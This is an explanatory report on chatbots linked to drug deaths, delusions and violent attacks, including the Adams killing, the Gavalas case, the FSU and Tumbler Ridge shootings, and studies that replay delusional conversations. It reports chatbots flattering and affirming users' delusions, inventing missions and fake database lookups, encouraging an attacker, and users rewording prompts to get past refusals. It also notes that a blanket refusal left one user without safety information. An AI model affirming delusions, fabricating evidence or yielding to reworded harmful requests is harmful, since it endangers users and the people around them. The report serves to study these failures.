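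The layout of an answer can add to this impression. In May 2025, according to PPC Land, ChatGPT offered Nelson two programs for lowering his tolerance to kratom and labeled one "Taper (Safest)". A reader could easily take the label to mean that the program was safe, though it only compared the two programs. ChatGPT also recommended other substances to ease withdrawal, including one that American regulators haven't approved and that can itself be addictive.

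A chatbot's refusal can make its later answer seem more trustworthy. After ChatGPT objected to a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, Nelson changed the wording until it gave him advice on a "moderate amount". That advice could look like a considered judgment that moderate amounts were acceptable, although nobody had examined him or checked what he meant by "moderate".

People who survive bad advice may also come to trust it. Suppose a hypothetical mixture of drugs has a 1 in 20 chance of killing someone each time they take it. Someone who takes it ten times has about a 60 percent chance of surviving, and may conclude that the advice is reliable. Nelson's blurred vision passed on May 17, as ChatGPT had predicted, so he had some reason to trust its next answer about the same drugs. He had also told his mother that ChatGPT had to be right because it could draw on "everything on the internet".

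### The argument for frank answers

Harm reduction is a public health approach to making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Its supporters argue that refusing to discuss drugs doesn't prevent people from taking them, and can leave them with worse information. In Nelson's first conversation, for example, he wanted to avoid an overdose, but the chatbot refused and gave him no safety information. A frank answer could have warned him never to mix kratom with alcohol or sedatives, not to use drugs alone, and to call an ambulance if someone was hard to wake or breathing slowly.

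Nelson's parents want a court to make ChatGPT automatically refuse questions about illicit drugs and end conversations during medical crises. On May 17, ending the conversation might have cut off Nelson's friend just as ChatGPT was urging emergency care. A safer rule would require ChatGPT to stop giving advice about taking more drugs but keep directing the user to help.

However, much of what ChatGPT told Nelson was not harm reduction, even though it praised his "harm reduction instincts" when he was planning to take more. A harm reduction worker may accept that someone is going to take a drug, but doesn't try to make the experience stronger. A good worker also wouldn't leave out a serious danger because the person found it worrying.

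A useful test of a chatbot's answer about drugs is whether it would help someone who only wanted to stay alive. A warning about mixing depressants would help, but a playlist or a dose chosen for stronger hallucinations would not. Some information, such as an upper dose limit, is harder to classify because it might persuade one person to take less and encourage another to take that much. A harm reduction worker who knows the person can judge which is more likely, but a chatbot may have only a few typed messages, which the user may have worded to get an answer.

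The alleged advice to Wan is harder to defend on these grounds. Even if she was determined to stop lamotrigine, she would have been safer if her doctor had known, she had had a blood test and someone had been nearby in case of a seizure. Advising her to hide the plan made it less likely that anyone would step in when her seizures continued.

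## Violence by people whose delusions a chatbot affirmed

Some users have killed, threatened or set out to attack other people after a chatbot agreed with their false beliefs. A *delusion* is a firm belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. Under the World Health Organization's definition, it must also be a belief that the person's culture doesn't share. Someone with a *persecutory delusion* believes that others are spying on them, plotting against them or trying to harm them. *Psychosis* is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking.

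A delusion often begins as a suspicion. Someone who only wonders whether a neighbor is watching them may still accept another explanation, so a listener's answer probably matters most at that stage.

A minority of the delusions in the reported chatbot cases are persecutory. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) found that grandiose delusions are more common, and that common themes include a spiritual mission, a conscious AI and a chatbot that returns the user's love. But grandiose beliefs can turn persecutory. A man who thinks he has made a great discovery may decide that the world ignores it because powerful people want to suppress it.

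### The sequence and the evidence for it

The violent cases follow roughly the same sequence. The user shares a suspicion, and the chatbot offers interpretations that support it. The user comes to see relatives, former partners or strangers as enemies, and then becomes violent. The evidence for each step varies greatly between cases.

| Case | User offers a suspicion | Chatbot supports it | Others look like enemies | An act follows |
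|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | He stated a plan, not a suspicion | Messages read in court | He chose his target for other reasons | Guilty plea |
| Readfield, Maine, February 2025 | Not public | Not public | Psychologist's testimony | Court record |
| Suzanne Adams, August 2025 | Chats her son posted | Chats her son posted | Chats her son posted | Police and medical examiner |
| Jonathan Gavalas, September 2025 | Gemini allegedly started the story | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint; he attacked nobody |
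| California stalking, 2025–2026 | The man's emails | His emails and the reports he sent | The reports | Complaint and criminal charges |

Only the Adams case has public chats for the first three steps, and even those are excerpts.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. Sarai said it was impressed when he wrote that he was an assassin, and replied "very wise" when he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen.

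Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced Chail in October 2023 to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. In his sentencing remarks, the judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had homicidal thoughts before that. Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. The idea and the target therefore did not come from Replika, but the chatbot did encourage Chail, who was lonely and thought Sarai was an angel he would join after death.

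The case predates ChatGPT and involved a much simpler program. Even a weak chatbot could encourage a user's plan, because agreeing with it requires little knowledge.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, worked in marketing and program management at technology companies until 2021. He divorced in 2018 and moved in with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. Police reports from late 2018 onward describe alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it cannot have caused the earliest of these problems.

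In October 2024, Soelberg began posting videos that compared chatbots. He later put many of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby, on Instagram and YouTube. Julie Jargon and Sam Kessler described them in the *Wall Street Journal* after the killing, and the lawsuit over his mother's death quotes them too. In the published exchanges, ChatGPT repeatedly turned everyday things into evidence of a plot:

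| What Soelberg raised | ChatGPT's answer, as published or alleged |
|---|---|
| New packaging on a bottle of vodka | It fit a covert attempt to kill him |
| A receipt for Chinese food | It contained symbols connected to his mother and a demon |
| A printer that blinked when he walked past | It was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device |
| Psychedelic drugs in his car's air vents, put there by his mother and her friend | This was part of a coordinated assassination attempt |
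| His own sanity | His risk of delusion was "near zero" |

ChatGPT praised his eye for detail and proposed a forensic analysis of the symbols in the receipt, though a friend would probably have seen nothing odd in it. It also reportedly suggested that he test whether his mother was a spy. Such a test is dangerous because a suspicious son can interpret almost any reaction as a sign of guilt. The answer about his sanity may have been the most harmful, since it removed a reason to doubt the others.

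Soelberg beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, then stabbed himself. Police found both bodies on August 5, 2025, after a neighbor requested a welfare check. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to August 3.

Nobody has published the complete conversations. Soelberg chose what to post, and he may have left out answers in which ChatGPT disagreed with him. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT never offered him a harmless explanation, but excerpts can't establish that. The quoted exchanges are good evidence that ChatGPT affirmed his belief that his mother was dangerous, but they contain no discussion of killing her and aren't good evidence that ChatGPT suggested violence.

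First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. The suit's central allegation is that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). It also alleges that OpenAI removed an instruction requiring ChatGPT to reject false premises. The estate's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told The Independent that the suit was the first to hold OpenAI accountable for risks to the public as well as to users. Adams had no say in how her son used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't argue that she misused its product or ignored its warnings.

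Another firm, Hagens Berman, has filed a separate suit over the deaths. The title of its press release, *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder Suicide in Massachusetts*, names the wrong state. The release openly acknowledges Soelberg's earlier decline, describes his life before 2018 as "normal, even idyllic," and argues that ChatGPT reflected his instability back at him with greater authority.

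OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. It said it was still training ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. The statement did not dispute the quotations or accept responsibility. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 can explain little of what ChatGPT told Soelberg that summer, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

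### Jonathan Gavalas's missions

Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man who killed himself on October 2, 2025. The suit alleges that Google's Gemini supplied much of Jonathan's delusion itself, whereas the user in the Adams case brought suspicions to the chatbot.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the man's family says the tone changed when he started using Gemini Live, which lets people speak to the chatbot aloud. Gemini allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for, called him its husband, claimed to be deflecting asteroids from Earth, and then sent him on missions to free it. eNCA's *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* adds that Gemini invented intelligence briefings and described his father as a foreign intelligence asset.

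According to the complaint, Gavalas put on tactical gear on September 29, took knives from his kitchen and drove for over an hour and a half to a storage site by Miami's main airport. Gemini had allegedly told him that a truck would bring a humanoid robot there. O'Brien (2026) reports that, according to the suit, he was supposed to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. No truck came, but if an ordinary delivery truck had arrived, Gavalas might have attacked its driver.

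The story mixed invented events with real places and things, such as a storage facility near Miami's airport that he could drive to. When he photographed the license plate of a black SUV, Gemini allegedly gave a fake lookup result saying the vehicle belonged to the operation against him. No lookup took place, according to IBTimes UK. Gemini also allegedly claimed to have broken into a Department of Homeland Security file server.

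Checking a story usually helps to expose an invention, as a map would have done for the tourists who set out for a canyon that doesn't exist. But Gavalas could check only the true parts of the story. He could see the car, for example, but had no access to the supposed database. Each real detail made the rest seem more reliable, even though a correct address is no evidence that anyone is sending a robot there.

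The complaint alleges that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to treat distress as material for a story, according to CBS News. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company said Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm and acknowledged that its models are not perfect.

The two accounts are compatible. A chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and a mission in the next, and a user who believes in the mission may dismiss the hotline number as part of the cover story. The published quotations don't establish how often each occurred or whether Gavalas first asked for a game, but the full log would.

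### A killing in Maine and a stalking suit in California

In Readfield, Maine, a man killed his wife with a fire poker and attacked his mother, who survived. A forensic psychologist testified that he used ChatGPT heavily and believed his wife was part machine, but the testimony does not show whether he told ChatGPT about this belief or how it answered. The evidence that he was ill is stronger than the evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Talking to ChatGPT for fourteen hours a day could have fed the delusion, but a person who is becoming psychotic may also withdraw from other people and talk to a chatbot instead.

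In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over a campaign of harassment by her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him, including from helicopters. She relies on his emails, the documents he sent and his descriptions of the conversations because she does not have his chat logs.

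In July 2025, she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied in one of those emails that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but after thousands of hours of his input it had accepted his findings and scored him "a level 10 in sanity". If his account is accurate, ChatGPT's answers contradicted him at first and changed as he kept pressing. He took the change as scientific confirmation. Like Soelberg, he had received a favorable assessment of his sanity from a program that could not examine him.

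ChatGPT also produced dozens of long reports about his former partner that resembled clinical assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent. Another cited an American Psychological Association style that does not exist. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts, and with ChatGPT he could generate them faster than she could answer them.

The complaint also concerns what OpenAI knew. On August 28, 2025, the company closed the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day, it told him the closure had been a mistake and restored his access. The woman reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it never followed up. He later left her threatening voicemails. In January 2026, police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with communicating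 bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the man's account already contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed and restored it in August. This allegation is weaker than it looks, because the woman knows the title from a screenshot that he sent around September 25, and he may have started the conversation after the review. Nobody outside OpenAI has established what the conversation contained.

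OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The suspension came after the suit was filed and five months after the woman had requested it.

### Real conversations about violence

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labeled the messages, then two researchers checked by hand every message it had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82.

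The chatbots discouraged violence after only 16.7 percent of those messages. The paper's introduction and a chart put the rate at which they encouraged it at a third of cases, but the main text puts it at 17 percent, which may be the discouragement rate given by mistake. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

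These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and many came from a support group. The percentages therefore describe conversations that were already harmful rather than ordinary use, but they show that the published Soelberg chats are not unique.

### Tests with simulated and replayed users

Researchers have also given different models the same delusional messages, which allows a fairer comparison. An early study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), by Jared Moore and others, assessed whether models could replace therapists and found that they encouraged delusional thinking, including larger and newer models. Later that year, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) put models through 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion grew and led toward a harmful act. All the models reinforced delusions to some degree, and on average they offered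 a safety intervention in only about 40 percent of the turns that called for one.

Twelve turns is short compared with Soelberg's months of use. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a script of 30 messages, one for each day. The imaginary user first asks whether companies track his data. He sleeps badly, grows isolated and suspects that someone is choosing what he sees online. By day 13, he asks whether targeted messages have influenced his family. Four trained psychology students rated each reply. The table gives the day on which each model first treated the messages as a possible mental health problem, and the number of days on which it advised the user to spend less time with chatbots or stop using them.

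| Model | First recognized a problem | Days advising a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 (both Pro and Flash), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the earliest warning, on day 3, and Sterna and colleagues consider it premature. The user had written that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and he asked whether corporations could track people closely enough to influence them. The thought of being watched is an early warning sign, but the question is reasonable, and a user who is told so early to stop talking and see a professional might stop mentioning his fears. The two GPT-5.1 models recognized the problem but presented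 themselves as the user's helper, even though the script had made AI part of his delusion.

As the user declined over the month, the four models that never recognized a problem gave fewer factual explanations and more emotional support and psychological interpretation. The finding about support is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about how supportive a reply was.

Each model had only one conversation, so small differences may be due to chance. The script also never changed, so the user ignored all good advice and gained nothing from bad advice. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead uses a language model to imitate users, based on real Reddit posts, and respond to what the chatbot writes. This makes the conversation more natural, but the patient's replies are then written by a language model.

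Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, avoided inventing a user. They took 589 stretches of real conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then went back to the original conversation for the next message. A second model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies. These are some of the results, as shares of replies:

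| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 2.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 51.0% |

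GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, so a company can greatly reduce this behavior. But newer and larger models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 facilitated violence about twice as often as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two columns on violence should be read with caution because each is based on conversations with only four people. A reply that did not discourage violence was not always a failure, since the user might have changed the subject by then. The figures in the first row are high partly because the researchers selected passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. This selection also helps explain why GPT-4o did better in the test than in the original conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o. The test also used a version from November 2024, before the sycophantic update, and left out ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions.

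Even GPT-5.4 produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often as Moore and colleagues gave it more of the earlier conversation. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, after controlling for the delusional content already in earlier replies. The 1.2 percent in the table may therefore understate the risk for someone who talks to a chatbot all day.

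### What an answering partner adds

Skeptics reply that delusions incorporate whatever technology is available, and that chatbots are only the latest content of an old illness. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. Later patients heard messages meant for them on the radio or television, and nobody concluded that broadcasters had made them ill. Au Yeung and colleagues take this argument seriously, noting that existing diagnoses may already cover these cases, that journalists hear about the dramatic ones, and that nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no harm.

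The argument fits some of the facts. Soelberg was in trouble years before ChatGPT existed, and Chail had thought of killing before he became psychotic. But an existing illness does not explain why a particular person became the target, or why the attack happened when it did. A chatbot might affect the choice of target or the timing without having caused the illness.

A radio also cannot answer, so the listener has to find the hidden message alone. Soelberg, by contrast, could upload his own receipt to the chatbot and get an interpretation of it that named his mother. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that people have long had delusions about technology, but that it is new for the technology to help build them. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people come to share a delusion.

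An online forum is a closer comparison, because its members answer and may agree. But a suspicious person has to wait for replies, and some of the strangers will probably object or lose interest. A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, with no third person present to disagree. Its answers can also compete with advice from people the user knows. When the woman in California suggested professional help, her former boyfriend had already received a different opinion from the chatbot.

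A chatbot could also be safer than a radio because it can respond to a delusion by suggesting that the person see a doctor. Most of GPT-5.4's replies avoided endorsing the delusion, and Claude Opus 4.5 advised the simulated user to step back on 23 of 30 days. It is unknown whether such advice works on real people. Someone whose suspicion is still tentative might listen, but a person with a fixed delusion might decide that the chatbot was part of the plot, or switch to another chatbot that affirmed the delusion.

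## Attacks discussed with a chatbot beforehand

Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas held delusions that a chatbot affirmed. Other people have discussed violence with a chatbot before an attack, but with no sign that it led them to believe something false. Some already wanted to hurt someone, and the answers were often accurate.

### Information, silence, encouragement and justification

A chatbot can contribute to an attack in four ways. It can give *ordinary information*, which most people want for harmless reasons and could find elsewhere. It can *fail to object*, carrying on as usual after the user writes something that would alarm a person. It can *encourage* the user by praising a plan or making the result sound attractive. It can supply a *justification*, a reason to think violence would be right or at least understandable.

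Someone who is hesitating over an attack might stop if a chatbot objected, or go ahead if it was encouraging. Someone who has already decided may need only information, though information can also encourage people. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, interviewed specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a person is likely to become violent. One had seen half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots and thought that technical answers gave insecure people an intoxicating feeling of power. The specialist is anonymous and the cases are confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

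The clearest example of a chatbot justifying violence comes from a lawsuit that two families filed against Character.AI in a Texas federal court in December 2024. Nobody died in the case. According to the complaint, a 17-year-old told one of the company's chatbots that his parents limited his screen time. The bot reportedly replied that it was not surprised by news stories of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that limits like his helped it understand why. That answer treats an ordinary household rule as abuse, and killing as an understandable response to it. A filter that looked only for dangerous instructions would miss the answer because it contains no help with carrying out an attack.

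A user can also build up a justification over many conversations. A Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" to justify his thinking, according to court documents that Mother Jones cites.

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six others. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, who faces the death penalty if convicted. His case is unusually well documented because the state attorney's office released his ChatGPT logs to journalists. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes thousands of exchanges over about a year.

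Many of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT had nothing to do with violence. He asked about history, Christianity, exercise and video games, and wrote about loneliness and failed attempts at dating. ChatGPT sometimes told him that it couldn't diagnose him, suggested a counselor and mentioned crisis hotlines, though it gave no number. From 2024 onward, he also asked about terrorism, and in March 2025 he asked about two earlier school shootings.

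In April, after complaining that everybody saw him as "a bug", he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university. He later asked whether one with three or more victims would make the national news, and ChatGPT replied that it almost certainly would. It also gave detailed answers to practical questions about firearms and the campus. According to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*, he had expressed suicidal thoughts on the morning of the attack before he asked about firearms and media coverage. ChatGPT's last answer came within minutes of the first shot and ended with an offer to tailor the advice further.

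In a statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The published excerpts mostly support this, since ChatGPT does not praise an attack in any of them, but they also show that it failed to object. A worried student might ask any one of these questions, but a person who had heard all of them, along with the talk of suicide, would probably have been alarmed. The answer about news coverage was factual, but it is harder to classify than OpenAI's statement implies, because ChatGPT was telling a man who felt ignored how many victims would get him noticed.

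Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. He did so after his prosecutors made an initial review of the logs, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The comparison is not very helpful, because a person who gave those answers would be guilty only if they had understood what the questions were for. The investigation concerns the company's responsibility, and its employees may never have seen the conversations before the attack.

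The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. A survivor filed a federal suit in August that also names more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It argued in one filing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

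### What ChatGPT wrote before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, and she had opened another.

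The conversations stayed private until September, when Mother Jones published quotations from them. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. On December 8, people suing OpenAI over the shooting filed court documents that quote the chats at greater length. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that the documents show ChatGPT encouraging the attack, but they are part of a lawsuit, and some of the quotations have words missing. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI expressed sympathy and did not address the quotations.

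If the filing's allegations are accurate, ChatGPT did far more here than in the Florida case. Van Rootselaar allegedly asked more than 100 questions about weapons between June 2025 and the attack, and ChatGPT treated them as routine. It also wrote scenes of mass killing that resembled what she later did. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, she had played out the scenario dozens of times. She got past refusals, allegedly with ChatGPT's help. Dozens of requests for the same violent scene, from someone also asking technical questions about weapons, are a much stronger warning than a single request, which is usually just for fiction.

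The filing's most serious quotations are about encouragement. ChatGPT allegedly congratulated Van Rootselaar on getting around her ban ("you escaped the cage, Jess") and wrote that it was "lucky" the ban had probably not involved the police. It also allegedly told her that an attack would make her famous and admired, which, according to the lawsuit, "validated her desire for notoriety". The promise of fame is encouragement more than justification, because it makes an attack attractive without making it seem right.

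### The decision not to call the police

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 under the category "furtherance of violent activities" (Newsday, 2026). O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation and banned the account, but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

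The letter doesn't mention that the staff disagreed. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw the conversations as a sign of possible real-world violence. Company leaders decided not to alert them.

A threat had to be both credible and imminent to meet the threshold. The attack was still eight months away, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. The rule itself is weak because someone who thinks about killing for months won't meet it until near the end, when little time remains to act. The chats may have been fairly specific even in June. OpenAI closed the account after she sought advice about mass killings at a real shopping mall, according to the Mother Jones report, as summarized by The Canadian Press.

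OpenAI says it began revising its criteria with outside experts some months before O'Leary's letter. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed a target, means and time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. O'Leary wrote this after the account's owner had killed eight people, and the letter doesn't say how many other accounts would meet the new criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much the threshold has moved.

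The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the account only after police had released her name. NPR, citing the court documents, reports that she had used the same device for both accounts. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk.

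It is uncertain whether a report in June would have saved anyone. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home over mental health concerns and had once taken guns away. They later returned those guns, but she used different ones in the attack. According to the lawsuit, the police might have intervened if they had also known about the chats. That is plausible, since officers who knew her history could have understood the chats better than OpenAI's reviewers did.

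### The Canadian response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa within weeks. The company promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that it had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argued that enforceable legal duties were needed because OpenAI's promises fell short of a concrete plan.

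Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. The bill's effect depends largely on details that "responsibly" leaves open, including when a company must call the police. British Columbia welcomed the bill but wanted it to go further (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

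Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province then filed its own suit in California, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police. Victims' families had filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026).

After the chats were published later that month, the debate shifted from what OpenAI had failed to report to what ChatGPT had written. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would deal with AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). OpenAI is challenging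 an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

### Seoul, Prestatyn, Massachusetts and other cases

A woman in Seoul faces murder charges over the deaths of two men in motel rooms in January and February 2026. Police allege she had asked ChatGPT about dangerous combinations of substances and whether they could kill someone. A truthful answer is also the warning Sam Nelson needed, so a chatbot that refused to give it would put other users at risk. Her question may matter more as evidence of what she knew than as a cause of the deaths.

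In October 2025, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, in Prestatyn, Wales. He had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for advice on committing a murder. It refused at first, but he got around the refusal.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. Investigators found that he had asked ChatGPT for ideas and fantasy stories about killing his family. A crime fiction writer might make a similar request, so its meaning depends on the rest of the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies.

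Mother Jones describes two other attacks. A suicidal military veteran consulted ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him public information and warnings against harmful acts. In Finland, a boy made hundreds of queries over nearly four months before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025, according to court documents.

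The table sorts the main cases by what is known about the chatbot's answers.

| Case | Information | Failure to object | Encouragement | Justification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | Yes | Yes | Disputed | None published | Released logs |
| Tumbler Ridge | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Unclear | Court filing that quotes chats |
| Seoul | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Police |
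| Prestatyn | Yes | Refused, then answered | None reported | None reported | Press reports |
| Massachusetts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Authorities |
| Texas | None reported | Alleged | Unclear | Alleged | Complaint |

Most of the unknowns result from how investigators use chats. A suspect's questions become public because they can help prove intent, but the chatbot's replies often remain private.

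### A reporter posing as an attacker

In late March 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones tested ChatGPT by asking a technical question about a firearm without giving a purpose, and got a detailed answer. In early April, the reporter asked again and added a remark about shooting many things quickly. ChatGPT gave another detailed answer, this time with encouragement. Sport shooters also practice shooting quickly, so this is only weak evidence that ChatGPT would help an obvious attacker.

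A later Mother Jones article (2026) describes a third test that left much less doubt. On April 14, a reporter opened a free account and simulated planning a mass shooting for about 20 minutes. ChatGPT resisted at first, but after some pushing it gave extensive advice and considerable encouragement. It continued even after the reporter mentioned imitating an earlier school shooter and preparing for return fire from the police. It eventually stopped when its safeguards seemed to start working again.

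A chatbot that refuses at the start and again at the end of a conversation can still give an attacker what they want in between. But the main test was a single conversation with one chatbot, so it can't show how often chatbots fail or how companies compare. *DelusionEval* compares models on violence by replaying conversations, but these came from people with delusions and may not predict how a model would treat someone calmly planning an attack. A better test would send the same messages to several chatbots many times. It would also count attempts to talk the user out of violence separately from refusals, because a bare refusal leaves the user free to rephrase the question.

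OpenAI declined to answer the magazine's written questions about how it handles the risk of violence. A senior source in the AI industry told the magazine that recent training had improved ChatGPT's safeguards. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the April article discloses.

### Reporting users to the police

The argument for more reporting is that chatbot companies may see warnings nobody else can. People who plan mass shootings often reveal their intentions beforehand, which specialists call *leakage*. When they do this on social media, a classmate or a stranger can report it, but usually only the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. A company whose reviewers have already seen an alarming conversation cannot easily claim that it didn't know.

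The main argument against it is that false alarms will vastly outnumber real ones. Let π be the share of users who are planning an attack, *s* the share of them that the software flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged user is planning an attack is then

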